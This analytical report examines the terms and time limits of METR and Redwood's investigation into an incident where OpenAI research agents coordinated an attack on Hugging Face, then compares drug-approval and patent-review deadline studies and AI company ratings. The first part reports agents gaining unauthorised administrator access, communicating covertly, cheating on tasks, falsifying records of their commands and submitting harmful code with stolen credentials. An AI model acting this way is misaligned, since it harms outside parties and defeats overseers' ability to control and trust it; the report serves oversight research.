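The first six questions resemble ones that METR had already proposed for incidents of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. METR's proposal had also asked whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement left out all of these, along with the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's own investigation and repairs. The choice of questions affected where a reader would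 look for a cause, because the seventh concerns the test, while the omitted question about training concerned how OpenAI built the model.

OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose the start date because that was when a model gained administrator access to Artifactory, the internal software store through which the agents later communicated. The investigators did not have permission to check whether a model had gained such access earlier. They could check the end date, when OpenAI said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place, and it matched both Hugging Face's account and the transcripts. In practice, nearly everything the team read dated from 7 July or later.

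The team ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. It spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but it could ask for more data, which it received several times.

The investigators could not run the main model. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and OpenAI said that after the incident it had deactivated and encrypted that model and cut off its own researchers' access too. The investigators could read what the agents had done, but they could not change one condition and run the agents again. This limited their answer to the seventh question. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and agents with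 impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. With access to the model, the investigators could have tested how much this mattered by giving it only solvable tasks and checking whether it still cheated. They had to rely on the agents' recorded reasoning instead.

METR's reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI took about the same amount of labour, although the first lasted three weeks and the second six days. One researcher worked at Anthropic, for a total of 15 working days if they took weekends off, and three people worked at OpenAI, for a total of 18. The tasks differed more. Each weakness found at Anthropic was a result by itself, but the reviewers at OpenAI had to reconstruct a sequence of events, and a missing piece could change the meaning of the rest.

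### What the earlier drafts lacked

OpenAI originally planned for two days, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. It then invited the team back on 5 and 6 August and on 15 and 16 August. Wijk and colleagues include a timeline of the whole process, so readers can see what the public would have read if the work had stopped earlier.

| Draft | Evidence behind it | What it lacked | What OpenAI then supplied |
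|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August, revised 2 August | About 285 transcripts selected by OpenAI, and the full message board | Time to study the board, and knowledge of how OpenAI had selected the data | A second visit, with answers about the data |
| 7 August, revised 13 August | The same transcripts, now searched systematically | Most of the agents' activity in the attack | A third visit, with 1,196 transcripts found by a simple search |
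| 19 August, revised 21 August | About 1,300 transcripts in all | A small part of the activity, and human checks on much of the analysis | Comments, redactions and final edits |

The team began with about 80 transcripts and some 150,000 entries from the message board. When it asked for more, OpenAI provided about 200 further transcripts and all 1.2 million board entries, most of them file fragments. The full board arrived late on the last day. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

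On 3 August, METR asked OpenAI for broader data. It offered to go ahead without the data if the report described the gap. OpenAI accepted, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble the data.

During the second visit, the team estimated how much of the attack on Hugging Face was missing from the transcripts. It took 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. It found only three, or 20%, but with such a small sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages about the attack, traced a quarter of them, and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity. This was a useful reply from a company under review, because OpenAI had selected the transcripts itself and its larger sample confirmed that they left out most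 of the attack.

OpenAI then offered the team a more complete set of data, which it had not done after the request of 3 August. The limitation stated in the draft of 7 August prompted the offer. If the investigators had agreed to leave the limitation out, OpenAI would have had less reason to find the data.

With the final set, the team sampled another 100 messages, traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, and probably identified who wrote six more. The investigators concluded that the agents in their data accounted for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. That wording is a little strong, since the sample alone is compatible with a share slightly below 95%, but the share is clearly higher than the earlier 30%. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, the investigators could read only a bit over 90% of the activity.

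Several conclusions changed as a result. After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. After the third, they could describe projects involving dozens or hundreds of agents and identify which agents had assigned the work. They also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the message board, was the name of an agent, usually one that coordinated much of the work. They had previously thought it referred to a stage of a project.

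The most important change concerned concealment, the subject of the fifth question. During the first visit, an AI tool searched between 10 and 30 transcripts for deception and missed that some agents had falsified the record of their own commands. In the full set, the team found at least 96 transcripts with falsified entries, about 7%. At that rate, a random sample of 10 transcripts has a 48% chance of containing none, and a sample of 30 has an 11% chance. A report based on the first visit alone would probably have omitted the falsification. The cases were small and obvious tests, but they showed that the transcripts, the team's main evidence, were not completely reliable.

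METR researcher Ajeya Cotra said the team learned about the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on its last day at OpenAI, according to The Indian Express article *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The team had run twelve automated searches across the transcripts but had no time to read or use much of the analysis from three of them, which covered joint projects, team structures and evasion of security checks.

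### Using AI to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If each had only one million, at three-quarters of a word per token, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read all 1,300. The three investigators had a few hundred hours between them, even though Cotra said they stayed until ten each night.

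METR gave most of the transcript reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using about $400,000 of free credits from the company. It took no other payment. The model's filters against cyberattacks interfered with the analysis until OpenAI switched them off. OpenAI also raised the limit on how much text the team could process, from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. Without that increase, the extra transcripts would have been much less useful in a two-day visit.

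The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and their work was often poor. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the team took some time to notice. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent in the attack used stolen credentials to submit harmful code under an innocent description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second agent's review suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood jokingly called the whole exercise a "slop-vestigation", and Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous".

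The investigation also had an unusual conflict of interest, because the team used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze an attack in which about 5% of the agents ran on the same model. The investigators noticed no lies in the model's analysis, but they were not confident that they would have caught any.

These problems affect some findings more than others. The number of messages comes from counting entries on the board, and people can check whether a particular agent wrote a particular message. Claims about what was rare or absent are much weaker. The team found few signs that agents tried to deceive humans, as opposed to automated checks, but it relied on AI searches for this and warned that they might have missed clearer cases. With more days at OpenAI, the team would still have needed AI analysis because there was so much text, but it could have checked more by hand.

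### What OpenAI could change

METR and Redwood secured in advance the right to describe the general scope and terms of the work, whatever OpenAI thought of the result. OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public.

OpenAI mostly removed technical detail. The private version of the report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, for intellectual property reasons, and the investigators paraphrased many of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some background on how it had trained and used the main model. The two sides agreed on wording to mark omissions. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

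This arrangement works well if readers can check the claim another way. For example, the team calculated that the agents had lost about 7.5% of their recorded running time when their computers were reset, but believed that only 3 to 4% of activity was lost. The reasons for the lower figure are redacted, but readers can compare it with the sample of traced messages, which gave a similar result. They have no comparable check on the missing background about the model's training.

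OpenAI's comments went beyond secrets and factual mistakes, and the investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Some of these changes may have improved the report. Brundage and colleagues recommend a public record of comments and answers, but there is none for this review, so readers cannot tell whether the changes softened any findings.

OpenAI had enough time to reply. It commented in four rounds, which took about one, five, one and three days, or roughly ten days in all. The investigators had less time to address the comments than OpenAI had to write them. They returned a revised draft within about a day in each of the first three rounds and published two days after the last. According to The Indian Express, they could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. The final two rounds came after their last visit, so they could not simply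 check the logs again if OpenAI disputed a passage in those rounds.

OpenAI also wrote its own report, which drew on the investigators' work. The company read every draft of the investigators' report, but they did not see OpenAI's before both came out on 26 August. The investigators also disclosed that they had no permission to check the claims in OpenAI's report.

OpenAI's report is 38 pages long, compared with METR's 91, and covers two months in less depth. It also describes earlier events that the outside team could not examine, so the public has only OpenAI's account of them. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, OpenAI found that agents had been leaving notes for one another during training runs in May and had obtained internet access by the end of that month. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the system the agents had used, but they found another way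 to communicate.

### Whether the investigation was independent

METR depends on AI companies for access, and its investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions but do not say which judgements they would otherwise have made differently. Lawrence Chan's remark that evaluators have to stay on a company's good side was about testing before release, but it seems to apply here too.

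Critics objected mainly to OpenAI's control over the terms. Buck Shlegeris is the chief executive of Redwood Research, Greenblatt's organisation, so he had no obvious reason to belittle the work. He told The Indian Express that the work covered a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He was more concerned about the agents' extensive compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, which continued after 13 July.

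That gap also weakened the evidence on questions the team did answer. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers running the message board, and could probably have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that the agents had done so, but had no transcripts from those days to check.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejected trade secrets as a reason to limit access. She said outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the companies behind them also have intellectual property to protect. Her comparison is a good answer to a developer that says such access is impossible, but it does not settle how much of what outsiders learn should be public. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, complained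 that no law required any of this. OpenAI could have chosen not to invite investigators.

The investigators defended the arrangement, saying it was very valuable to bring in outsiders early, even while OpenAI was still working out what had happened. They praised OpenAI's staff for answering questions openly and supplying more data on request, and called the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI called it an important precedent and said it would use what it had learned to better support future investigations.

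In a post on 28 July, summarised by The Decoder, METR said that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The OpenAI investigation was the narrower kind and took four weeks from agreement to publication, including six days at the company. METR thought a full investigation would also let outsiders run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for earlier examples. OpenAI offered none of this for the main model, so a longer stay on the same terms would still not have explained where the behaviour came from.

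The critics are right about the terms, but the report is still useful. It is good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, because the team measured how much of the record it had and described the gaps. It is much weaker on how serious the whole episode was and whether OpenAI has fixed the causes, since the agreement excluded both questions. The investigation's success also depended on two return visits that OpenAI did not have to offer. A less cooperative company could have stopped after the first, leaving the team unable to reach confident conclusions.

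### Other reviews at OpenAI

While the Hugging Face investigation was under way, METR and Redwood were testing OpenAI's internal monitoring, in a review that more closely resembled the one at Anthropic. Each organisation sent one researcher for three weeks, from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used company devices that never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had repaired all those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the repairs.

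The public learned less from this review, and later. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and this time the evaluators could not independently disclose its redactions. Secrecy is easier to justify here than in the Hugging Face investigation, because a detailed account of weak monitoring could help someone evade it. Still, readers cannot allow for missing information if they do not know it is missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

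In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR is to carry out two assessments, one on alignment and one on monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. As described, neither assessment covers the parts of the July incident that METR could not investigate.

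Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that these agreements repeat the earlier fault, because OpenAI still has the final say over much of what the outsiders examine. For example, OpenAI will select the employees Apollo can speak to, and may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but agrees they fall short of Altman's promise.

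Apollo's terms improve on the August terms in some respects. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, which is long enough to request missing data and use it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. The rule on interviews is stricter. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

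## Deadlines in drug approval and patent examination

There seems to be no published study of how the length of an AI review affects its findings. A direct experiment would randomly assign teams either five or twenty days with a model and compare their findings. If one review costs $300,000 to $600,000, as Brundage and colleagues estimate, an experiment with ten teams in each group would cost $6 million to $12 million.

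The existing work on AI consists of arguments and theory. Charnock and colleagues base their case for longer reviews on published evaluation reports, earlier literature and discussions with experts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), red teams, the groups that search a system for weaknesses, often miss faults when they have limited access or resources. The number of rounds of attack can also change what they find.

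Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far one result can shift belief under a fixed testing budget. In an example with invented rates, a model does harm in either 1% or 5% of attempts, and a reviewer wants to know which. A hundred attempts without harm are about 60 times as likely at the lower rate, which is strong evidence for it. If both rates were a thousand times smaller, the same hundred attempts would provide almost no evidence, and the reviewer would need about 100,000 to learn as much. Kaur compared eight sets of tests against this kind of limit and found them adequate for frequent harms, but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. An extra week of the same tests would not close that gap.

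There is also no agreed point at which a reviewer has done enough. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats the right amount of elicitation as an open question, because further improvement is always possible.

Drug regulators and patent offices have reviewed applications under time limits for decades, and researchers have compared their decisions with what happened later.

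### The approval clock for American drugs

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States. For two decades before 1992 it had no time limit for reviewing them, and critics complained that it was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies paid fees that the FDA used to hire staff, and in return the FDA aimed to finish reviews by set deadlines. The deadline was initially 12 months for standard drugs and six for priority drugs, which improved significantly on existing treatments or had no satisfactory alternative. In 1997 the standard deadline fell to 10 months.

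The FDA's annual target was to meet these deadlines for nine drugs in ten. No law required it to do so, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (2008). But if it fell short, the agency risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for staff, as Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues explain in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). Once a drug had missed its deadline, it could no longer count towards the target, so the agency had much less reason to hurry.

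Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs given more time. Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, who were FDA officials, challenged the result in the same journal that year. Nardinelli and Lanthier returned to the subject in a 2017 paper with Schick and others. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, cite both papers as challenges to the robustness of the original findings.

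Carpenter's 2012 article covers a longer period than the 2008 article and still finds the association. But Carpenter is an author of both, and Nardinelli and Lanthier worked on both challenges, so neither side's later paper is an independent check on its earlier paper.

One of the 2012 article's two parts examines when the FDA approved 1,034 new drugs between 1950 and 2008. For each month, Carpenter and colleagues estimated the *hazard* of approval, the chance that a drug still under review gets approved that month. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the hazard was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen nearly twelvefold. It was still high in the seventh month, so the FDA did not immediately neglect drugs that missed the deadline.

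Standard drugs provide better evidence that the deadline caused this pattern. Approvals clustered in the twelfth month when the deadline was 12 months, and in the tenth after Congress shortened it to 10. Before 1992 they clustered in neither month. If the FDA had needed about a year to review a difficult drug, approvals should have kept clustering in the twelfth month after the deadline changed.

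The evidence on safety is weaker. Carpenter and colleagues studied 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, and compared those approved in the last two months before the deadline with the rest. They adjusted for the disease, the year of submission, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience.

Drugs approved just before the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a *black-box warning*, a prominent safety warning on the label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Safety alerts were also more common for these drugs. Companies discontinued some dosage forms of these drugs more often, but that difference was not statistically significant.

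These are odds ratios, which exaggerate the difference in probability when an event is common. If a hypothetical 5% of the other drugs later received a black-box warning, a ratio of 3.27 would mean that about 15% of the drugs approved near the deadline also did. Withdrawals are rare, so the larger ratio depends on a small number of drugs, and a few disputed cases could change it considerably.

Another possible explanation is that the FDA approves straightforward drugs early and leaves harder ones until the deadline. Those harder drugs might then have more problems even if the final weeks of review were careful. The adjustments for priority and novelty reduce this concern, but two drugs for the same disease can still differ in how clear their trial results are.

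Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the damage from deadlines happens late in the review. Based on data from the FDA's advisory committees, they suspect that an approaching deadline cuts short the final deliberations and the work on labels and warnings. A drug might therefore deserve approval but reach doctors with inadequate instructions. The sample contains only approved drugs, so it cannot show whether deadlines also led the FDA to turn down good ones.

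### The December rush

Regulators also hurry to meet dates that no law or policy sets. Cohen and colleagues examined 3,312 drug approvals in the United States between 1980 and 2016 and 4,871 in Europe, China, Japan and South Korea between 1980 and 2014. December had 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% elsewhere, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month.

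Drug approvals rose in the United States in the week before Thanksgiving, but not in Europe or Asia. Before Lunar New Year, they rose in China, Japan and South Korea, but not in the United States or Europe. Cohen and colleagues conclude that regulators were finishing pending work before a break. An annual quota would not explain the December surge in American approvals, because the FDA's reporting year ends in September.

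Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs approved at other times. The December drugs had even more reports in years when an unusually large share of approvals came in December. A nine-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with roughly 10% more reports per drug.

Cohen and colleagues checked whether regulators were leaving the most difficult drugs until the end of the year. They found that drugs approved in December were no more novel than others in their chemistry or in how they worked. They also considered whether companies timed applications to get a hurried review. In the United States, a decision would be due in December for a standard application submitted in February or a priority application submitted in June. Drugs with December due dates had no more adverse effects than others, which suggests that the problem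 was related to when regulators actually made the decision.

Reports of suspected adverse effects from doctors, patients and companies are an imperfect measure of harm. Drugs that more people take attract more reports. The American result held after adjustments for market size, but Cohen and colleagues could not observe the benefits to patients. They estimate that rushed approvals cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. That figure assumes that haste caused all the additional reports and that the reported drug caused each death, so it is much less reliable than the count of December approvals.

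Faster review also gave some patients useful treatments sooner. Average FDA review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News. If the FDA was previously too cautious, loosening its standard somewhat could have been an improvement. But Cohen and colleagues point out that this would be a reason to loosen the standard all year, not just before Thanksgiving.

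They propose two remedies. A regulator could limit approvals in any month to twice the average of the preceding 11 months, or hold back drugs approved in a busy period for a final check, for example in early January.

### Patent examiners with fewer hours

Patent examination is a cleaner test of the effect of time, because the US Patent and Trademark Office gives its examiners a set number of hours for each application. The examiner searches for *prior art* (earlier patents and publications) and decides whether the invention is new and not obvious, which takes 19 hours on average. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who cannot give a reason to reject it must grant the patent.

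In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Frakes and Wasserman used the fact that examiners get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. Each promotion cuts the time by about 10 to 15%. An examiner at GS-7, a low grade on the federal pay scale, has roughly twice as long for the same application as one at GS-14.

Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, using data on about 9,000 examiners and more than a million applications decided by July 2012. Comparing junior with senior examiners would not isolate the effect of review time, because the people who stay and win promotion may always have been more willing to grant patents. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners should not receive better inventions.

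The researchers still had to separate the effect of experience from that of the time allowance, since examiners also learn as they are promoted. They could do this because examiners spend different lengths of time at each grade. Two examiners with six years of experience might have different allowances, and one examiner might spend several years at the same grade with the same allowance.

The table shows the hours allowed for inventions in artificial intelligence, one of the fields with the largest allowances, and the change in grant rates across all fields. The last column separates out the effect of years of experience.

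| Grade | Hours per AI application | Rise in grant rate since GS-7, percentage points | Rise after allowing for experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, with authority to sign some decisions | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Halving examiners' review time was associated with a rise of 10 to 19 percentage points in the grant rate, which averaged 68% overall. The pattern within each grade supports the view that having less time led examiners to grant more patents. An examiner's grant rate jumped on promotion, then gradually fell until the next one. If experience alone made examiners more lenient, the rate should have kept rising between promotions. Higher pay is also an unlikely cause, because examiners get raises within a grade too.

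The examiners' work changed as one would expect if they were short of time. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner often has to combine several earlier documents, which takes longer than finding one document that already describes it. The share of rejections based on obviousness fell by about five percentage points between pay grades GS-7 and GS-14. The share of prior art in granted patents that was cited by the examiner, a rough sign of how hard the examiner searched, fell by two to five points.

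Grant rates rose even at earlier promotions, where formal supervision stayed the same, so any carelessness caused by lighter supervision at the highest grades would not explain those increases. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that supervisors might informally relax their checks at the earlier grades, but a fall specifically in obviousness rejections fits a shortage of time better.

To find out whether the additional patents were weaker, they looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were seven percentage points less likely to succeed at both foreign offices than those granted at GS-7. That is a large fall for an average. Suppose an examiner first grants 60 of 100 applications, and 48% of those also succeed abroad, which is about 29. After promotion, the examiner grants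 70, and 41% succeed abroad, which is again about 29. The ten additional patents would then have added almost no foreign successes. (The starting figures are invented, and the real estimate has a wide margin of error.)

Frakes and Wasserman calculate that giving every patent examiner as many hours per application as a GS-7 examiner gets would lower the overall grant rate by about 14 percentage points, or 40,000 to 45,000 patents a year. With the same budget, the patent office would process fewer applications and inventors would wait longer. They estimate that savings on later lawsuits would more than cover the cost of the extra examination time, but this estimate depends on their assumptions about litigation.

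### Scarce time and bunching

The patent and drug studies support different explanations for why deadlines harm a review. One is *scarce time*, where reviewers have too little time for each case. The other is *bunching*, where they have enough time on average but make too many decisions just before a deadline.

A team with 100 working days for ten reviews can spend ten days on each. If a budget cut leaves it with 50 days, each review gets five, and all of them may suffer. If the team keeps its 100 days but has to finish three reviews in the same ten-day period, those three get little more than three days each, unless the team started them earlier. The other seven could have more time than they need.

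The patent results are evidence about the effects of scarce time, because a promoted examiner has fewer hours for every application, whatever the date. The drug results are mainly evidence about the bunching of decisions near deadlines. The 1992 law gave the FDA more staff along with its deadlines, so reviewers may not have had less working time for the average drug. Carpenter and colleagues also compared two groups of drugs under the same deadlines, so a general shortage of time would have affected both. The two problems can overlap. The patent office checks examiners' quotas every two weeks, and Cohen and colleagues cite research that found spikes in patent approvals too.

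Giving reviewers more time for each case would ease time pressure, but it might only postpone the bunching of decisions at the deadline. When Congress moved the deadline for standard drugs, approvals bunched at the new one. Staggering due dates would do more to reduce bunching, as would finishing the label or the final report before the last week.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

FDA and patent examiners can refuse an application, but most outside AI evaluators can only report to the developer. A rushed evaluator may therefore give the developer false reassurance, rather than wrongly approve a model.

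Unlike a patent examiner, an AI evaluator can end a review without reaching a conclusion, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released the model anyway, so the practical effect was similar to that of the patent rule, and the product went ahead because nobody had made a case against it.

It is less certain which way deadlines would skew AI reviews. Cohen and colleagues suggest that drug regulators lean towards approval because the public can count approvals, while the harm from a bad drug may take years to appear. AI evaluators get no such credit when a company releases a model. Depending on the company for access could still bias them in its favour, but a hurried test can also exaggerate a danger. A developer cannot use the patent figures to estimate how many dangers a shorter AI review would miss.

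The testing in an AI safety review is more like patent examination than drug approval. The FDA mostly judges evidence that companies gathered over five to ten years of human trials, and an application can exceed 100,000 pages. A patent examiner has to search for evidence against the application, just as an AI evaluator has to search for ways to make the model fail. With less time, both find less evidence and can give it less thought.

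AI models also change much faster than the things drug and patent reviewers examine. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 within about three months of Opus 4.5, while the FDA allowed ten months to review a standard drug. A review that long could finish after customers had moved to the next model. The drug studies are also harder to repeat for AI. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, so researchers can count its adverse effects years later, but an AI model may leave the market before its faults become apparent.

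Cohen and colleagues propose a final check for drugs after a busy period, and such a check could be easier to arrange for AI. When a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can restrict it within hours if a reviewer finds an error after launch. This would not work for a model whose files anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

Evaluators could also study the effect of time, without waiting for an expensive experiment, by recording the day they make each finding. If they are still making important findings on the last day, as happened in METR's investigation at OpenAI, the review probably ended too early. If they make findings at an even rate but write all their conclusions in the final two days, an earlier deadline for the first draft may help more than another week of testing.

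## Public ratings of AI companies and their chance to contest them

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) sent 13 AI companies their draft scores for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, gave them a week to respond, and recorded how much the scores changed afterward. Ratings like this do not require access to unreleased models. Raters use published documents and whatever the companies choose to tell them, so they can rate a company that refuses to take part.

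### What the two indices rate

The transparency index, based at Stanford University, measures how much a company makes public about its main *foundation model*, a large model that developers can adapt for many products. It has 100 indicators worth one point each, on subjects such as training data, electricity use and rules for customers. A company earns each point just by disclosing the information, so two companies that publish their electricity use both get the point, even if one uses a thousand times as much as the other. The average score in the 2025 edition was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

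The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates how safely AI companies behave. A panel of seven outside experts reviews evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including tests for dangerous capabilities, plans for controlling future systems and protection for whistleblowers. The experts give each company letter grades in the areas they know well and decide for themselves how to weigh the indicators. The institute then averages the grades. In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic received the highest grade of the nine companies, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

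| | Transparency index, 2025 | Safety index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | On each company's main model as of May 2025, with updates accepted after the draft | Closed on 3 June 2026 |
| Time to supply information | 4 weeks, plus up to 2 on request | At most 44 days |
| Time to answer a draft | 1 week for a first response | No such stage in the published method |
| Companies that supplied information | 7 of 23 contacted | 5 of 9 rated |
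| Companies rated without it | 6 | 4 |

The 44 days run from 20 April, when the institute emailed its survey, to the day the evidence closed and went to the panel.

### A week to answer draft scores

Seven companies wrote their own reports for the 2025 transparency index: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The researchers compiled reports on Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI from public sources. Two researchers then scored every indicator independently. They agreed 89% of the time and settled the other 138 cases by discussion.

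All 13 companies, including those that had not submitted a report, received a draft with a score and a reason for each indicator. They had one week to send a first response. Many then exchanged long emails with the researchers and met them online. This stage ran through August and September, so companies could take more than a week to contest their scores. They also received the final reports to check before publication.

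On average, companies clarified, corrected or otherwise updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. That average can't cover all 13 companies, because no whole number of points divided by 13 gives 9.71. A total of 68 points shared by seven companies would fit. Wan and colleagues do not name the seven, but they are probably the ones that had written their own reports.

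AI21 Labs gained the most, rising 19 points from 47 in the draft to a final 66. In the final table, 47 would have put it one point above Anthropic, at the top of a middle group that averaged 36. Its score of 66 put it clearly with IBM and Writer, the two other companies that disclosed far more than the rest. A reader of the draft would have thought only those two stood out.

AI21 Labs had at least four weeks to write its report, and the researchers had supplied a sample answer for every indicator. It still scored 19 points below what it could justify, probably because a company cannot see how raters will apply a criterion until they have applied it. A draft that explains each score shows the company exactly what is missing, so a week to respond to that draft is much more useful than an extra week to write the report.

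The published averages do not separate new evidence from corrected errors or arguments about the criteria. A few scores changed because the researchers made their standards consistent across companies. New evidence clearly mattered in the previous edition, the 2024 index. Companies writing reports for it disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and these disclosures accounted for about half of the points that AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer received.

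A company can also earn a point with its reply without disclosing the information the indicator covers. For example, under a rule introduced in 2025, a company that doesn't know how much electricity its rented computers used gets the point if it says so and names the cloud provider. This is fair to the company, which can't disclose a figure it doesn't have, but it leaves the public without that figure.

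The rise in scores probably makes the drafts look harsher than they were. Companies have reason to challenge a zero but not a point they did not deserve, so mistakes in their favour are more likely to go uncorrected. Raters could correct for this by rechecking a sample of the points they awarded while companies contest the points they were denied.

The exchanges did not remove every mistake. The published paper gives Anthropic's score as 46 in one place and 43 in another, and Meta's as 31 and 28. The higher figures fit the reported averages, and the lower ones may be left over from an earlier round of scoring.

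### Grades without a draft

Companies can influence the safety index mainly before grading, by publishing more or answering the survey. The survey covers matters that companies often keep private, such as whistleblowing rules, outside testing and internal use of new models. The Future of Life Institute publishes the answers in full, so readers can check what a company contributed. In METR's investigation at OpenAI, by contrast, the company's comments on the drafts stayed private.

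Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, but the panel could also assess Meta and Google DeepMind from their survey answers or related published material. A public statement can also count as a reply. For example, the report records that Alibaba and Z.ai deny American allegations that they have links to the Chinese military.

No company can respond to the panel's reading of the evidence before the grades come out. A short accuracy review would probably have caught at least one mistake. The summary table gives OpenAI an overall C, while the text gives it a C+ for the same score of 2.28. On the institute's scale, a C+ corresponds to 2.3, so the table seems to be right.

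Companies might also want to dispute what the index counts as safety. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could reply that refusing to sign shows a disagreement about policy and reveals nothing about how it tests its models. The panel might reject that argument, but companies currently have no opportunity to present it.

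As a private body, the institute has no legal duty to hear companies first, but its grades can still damage them. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) covered the winter 2025 edition, and its headline named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI as having earned some of the worst grades possible. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), published on 7 July, 11 weeks after the survey went out, reported that xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the next edition. Giving companies one more week to check a draft would have added little to that schedule, and the panel could still have left every grade unchanged.

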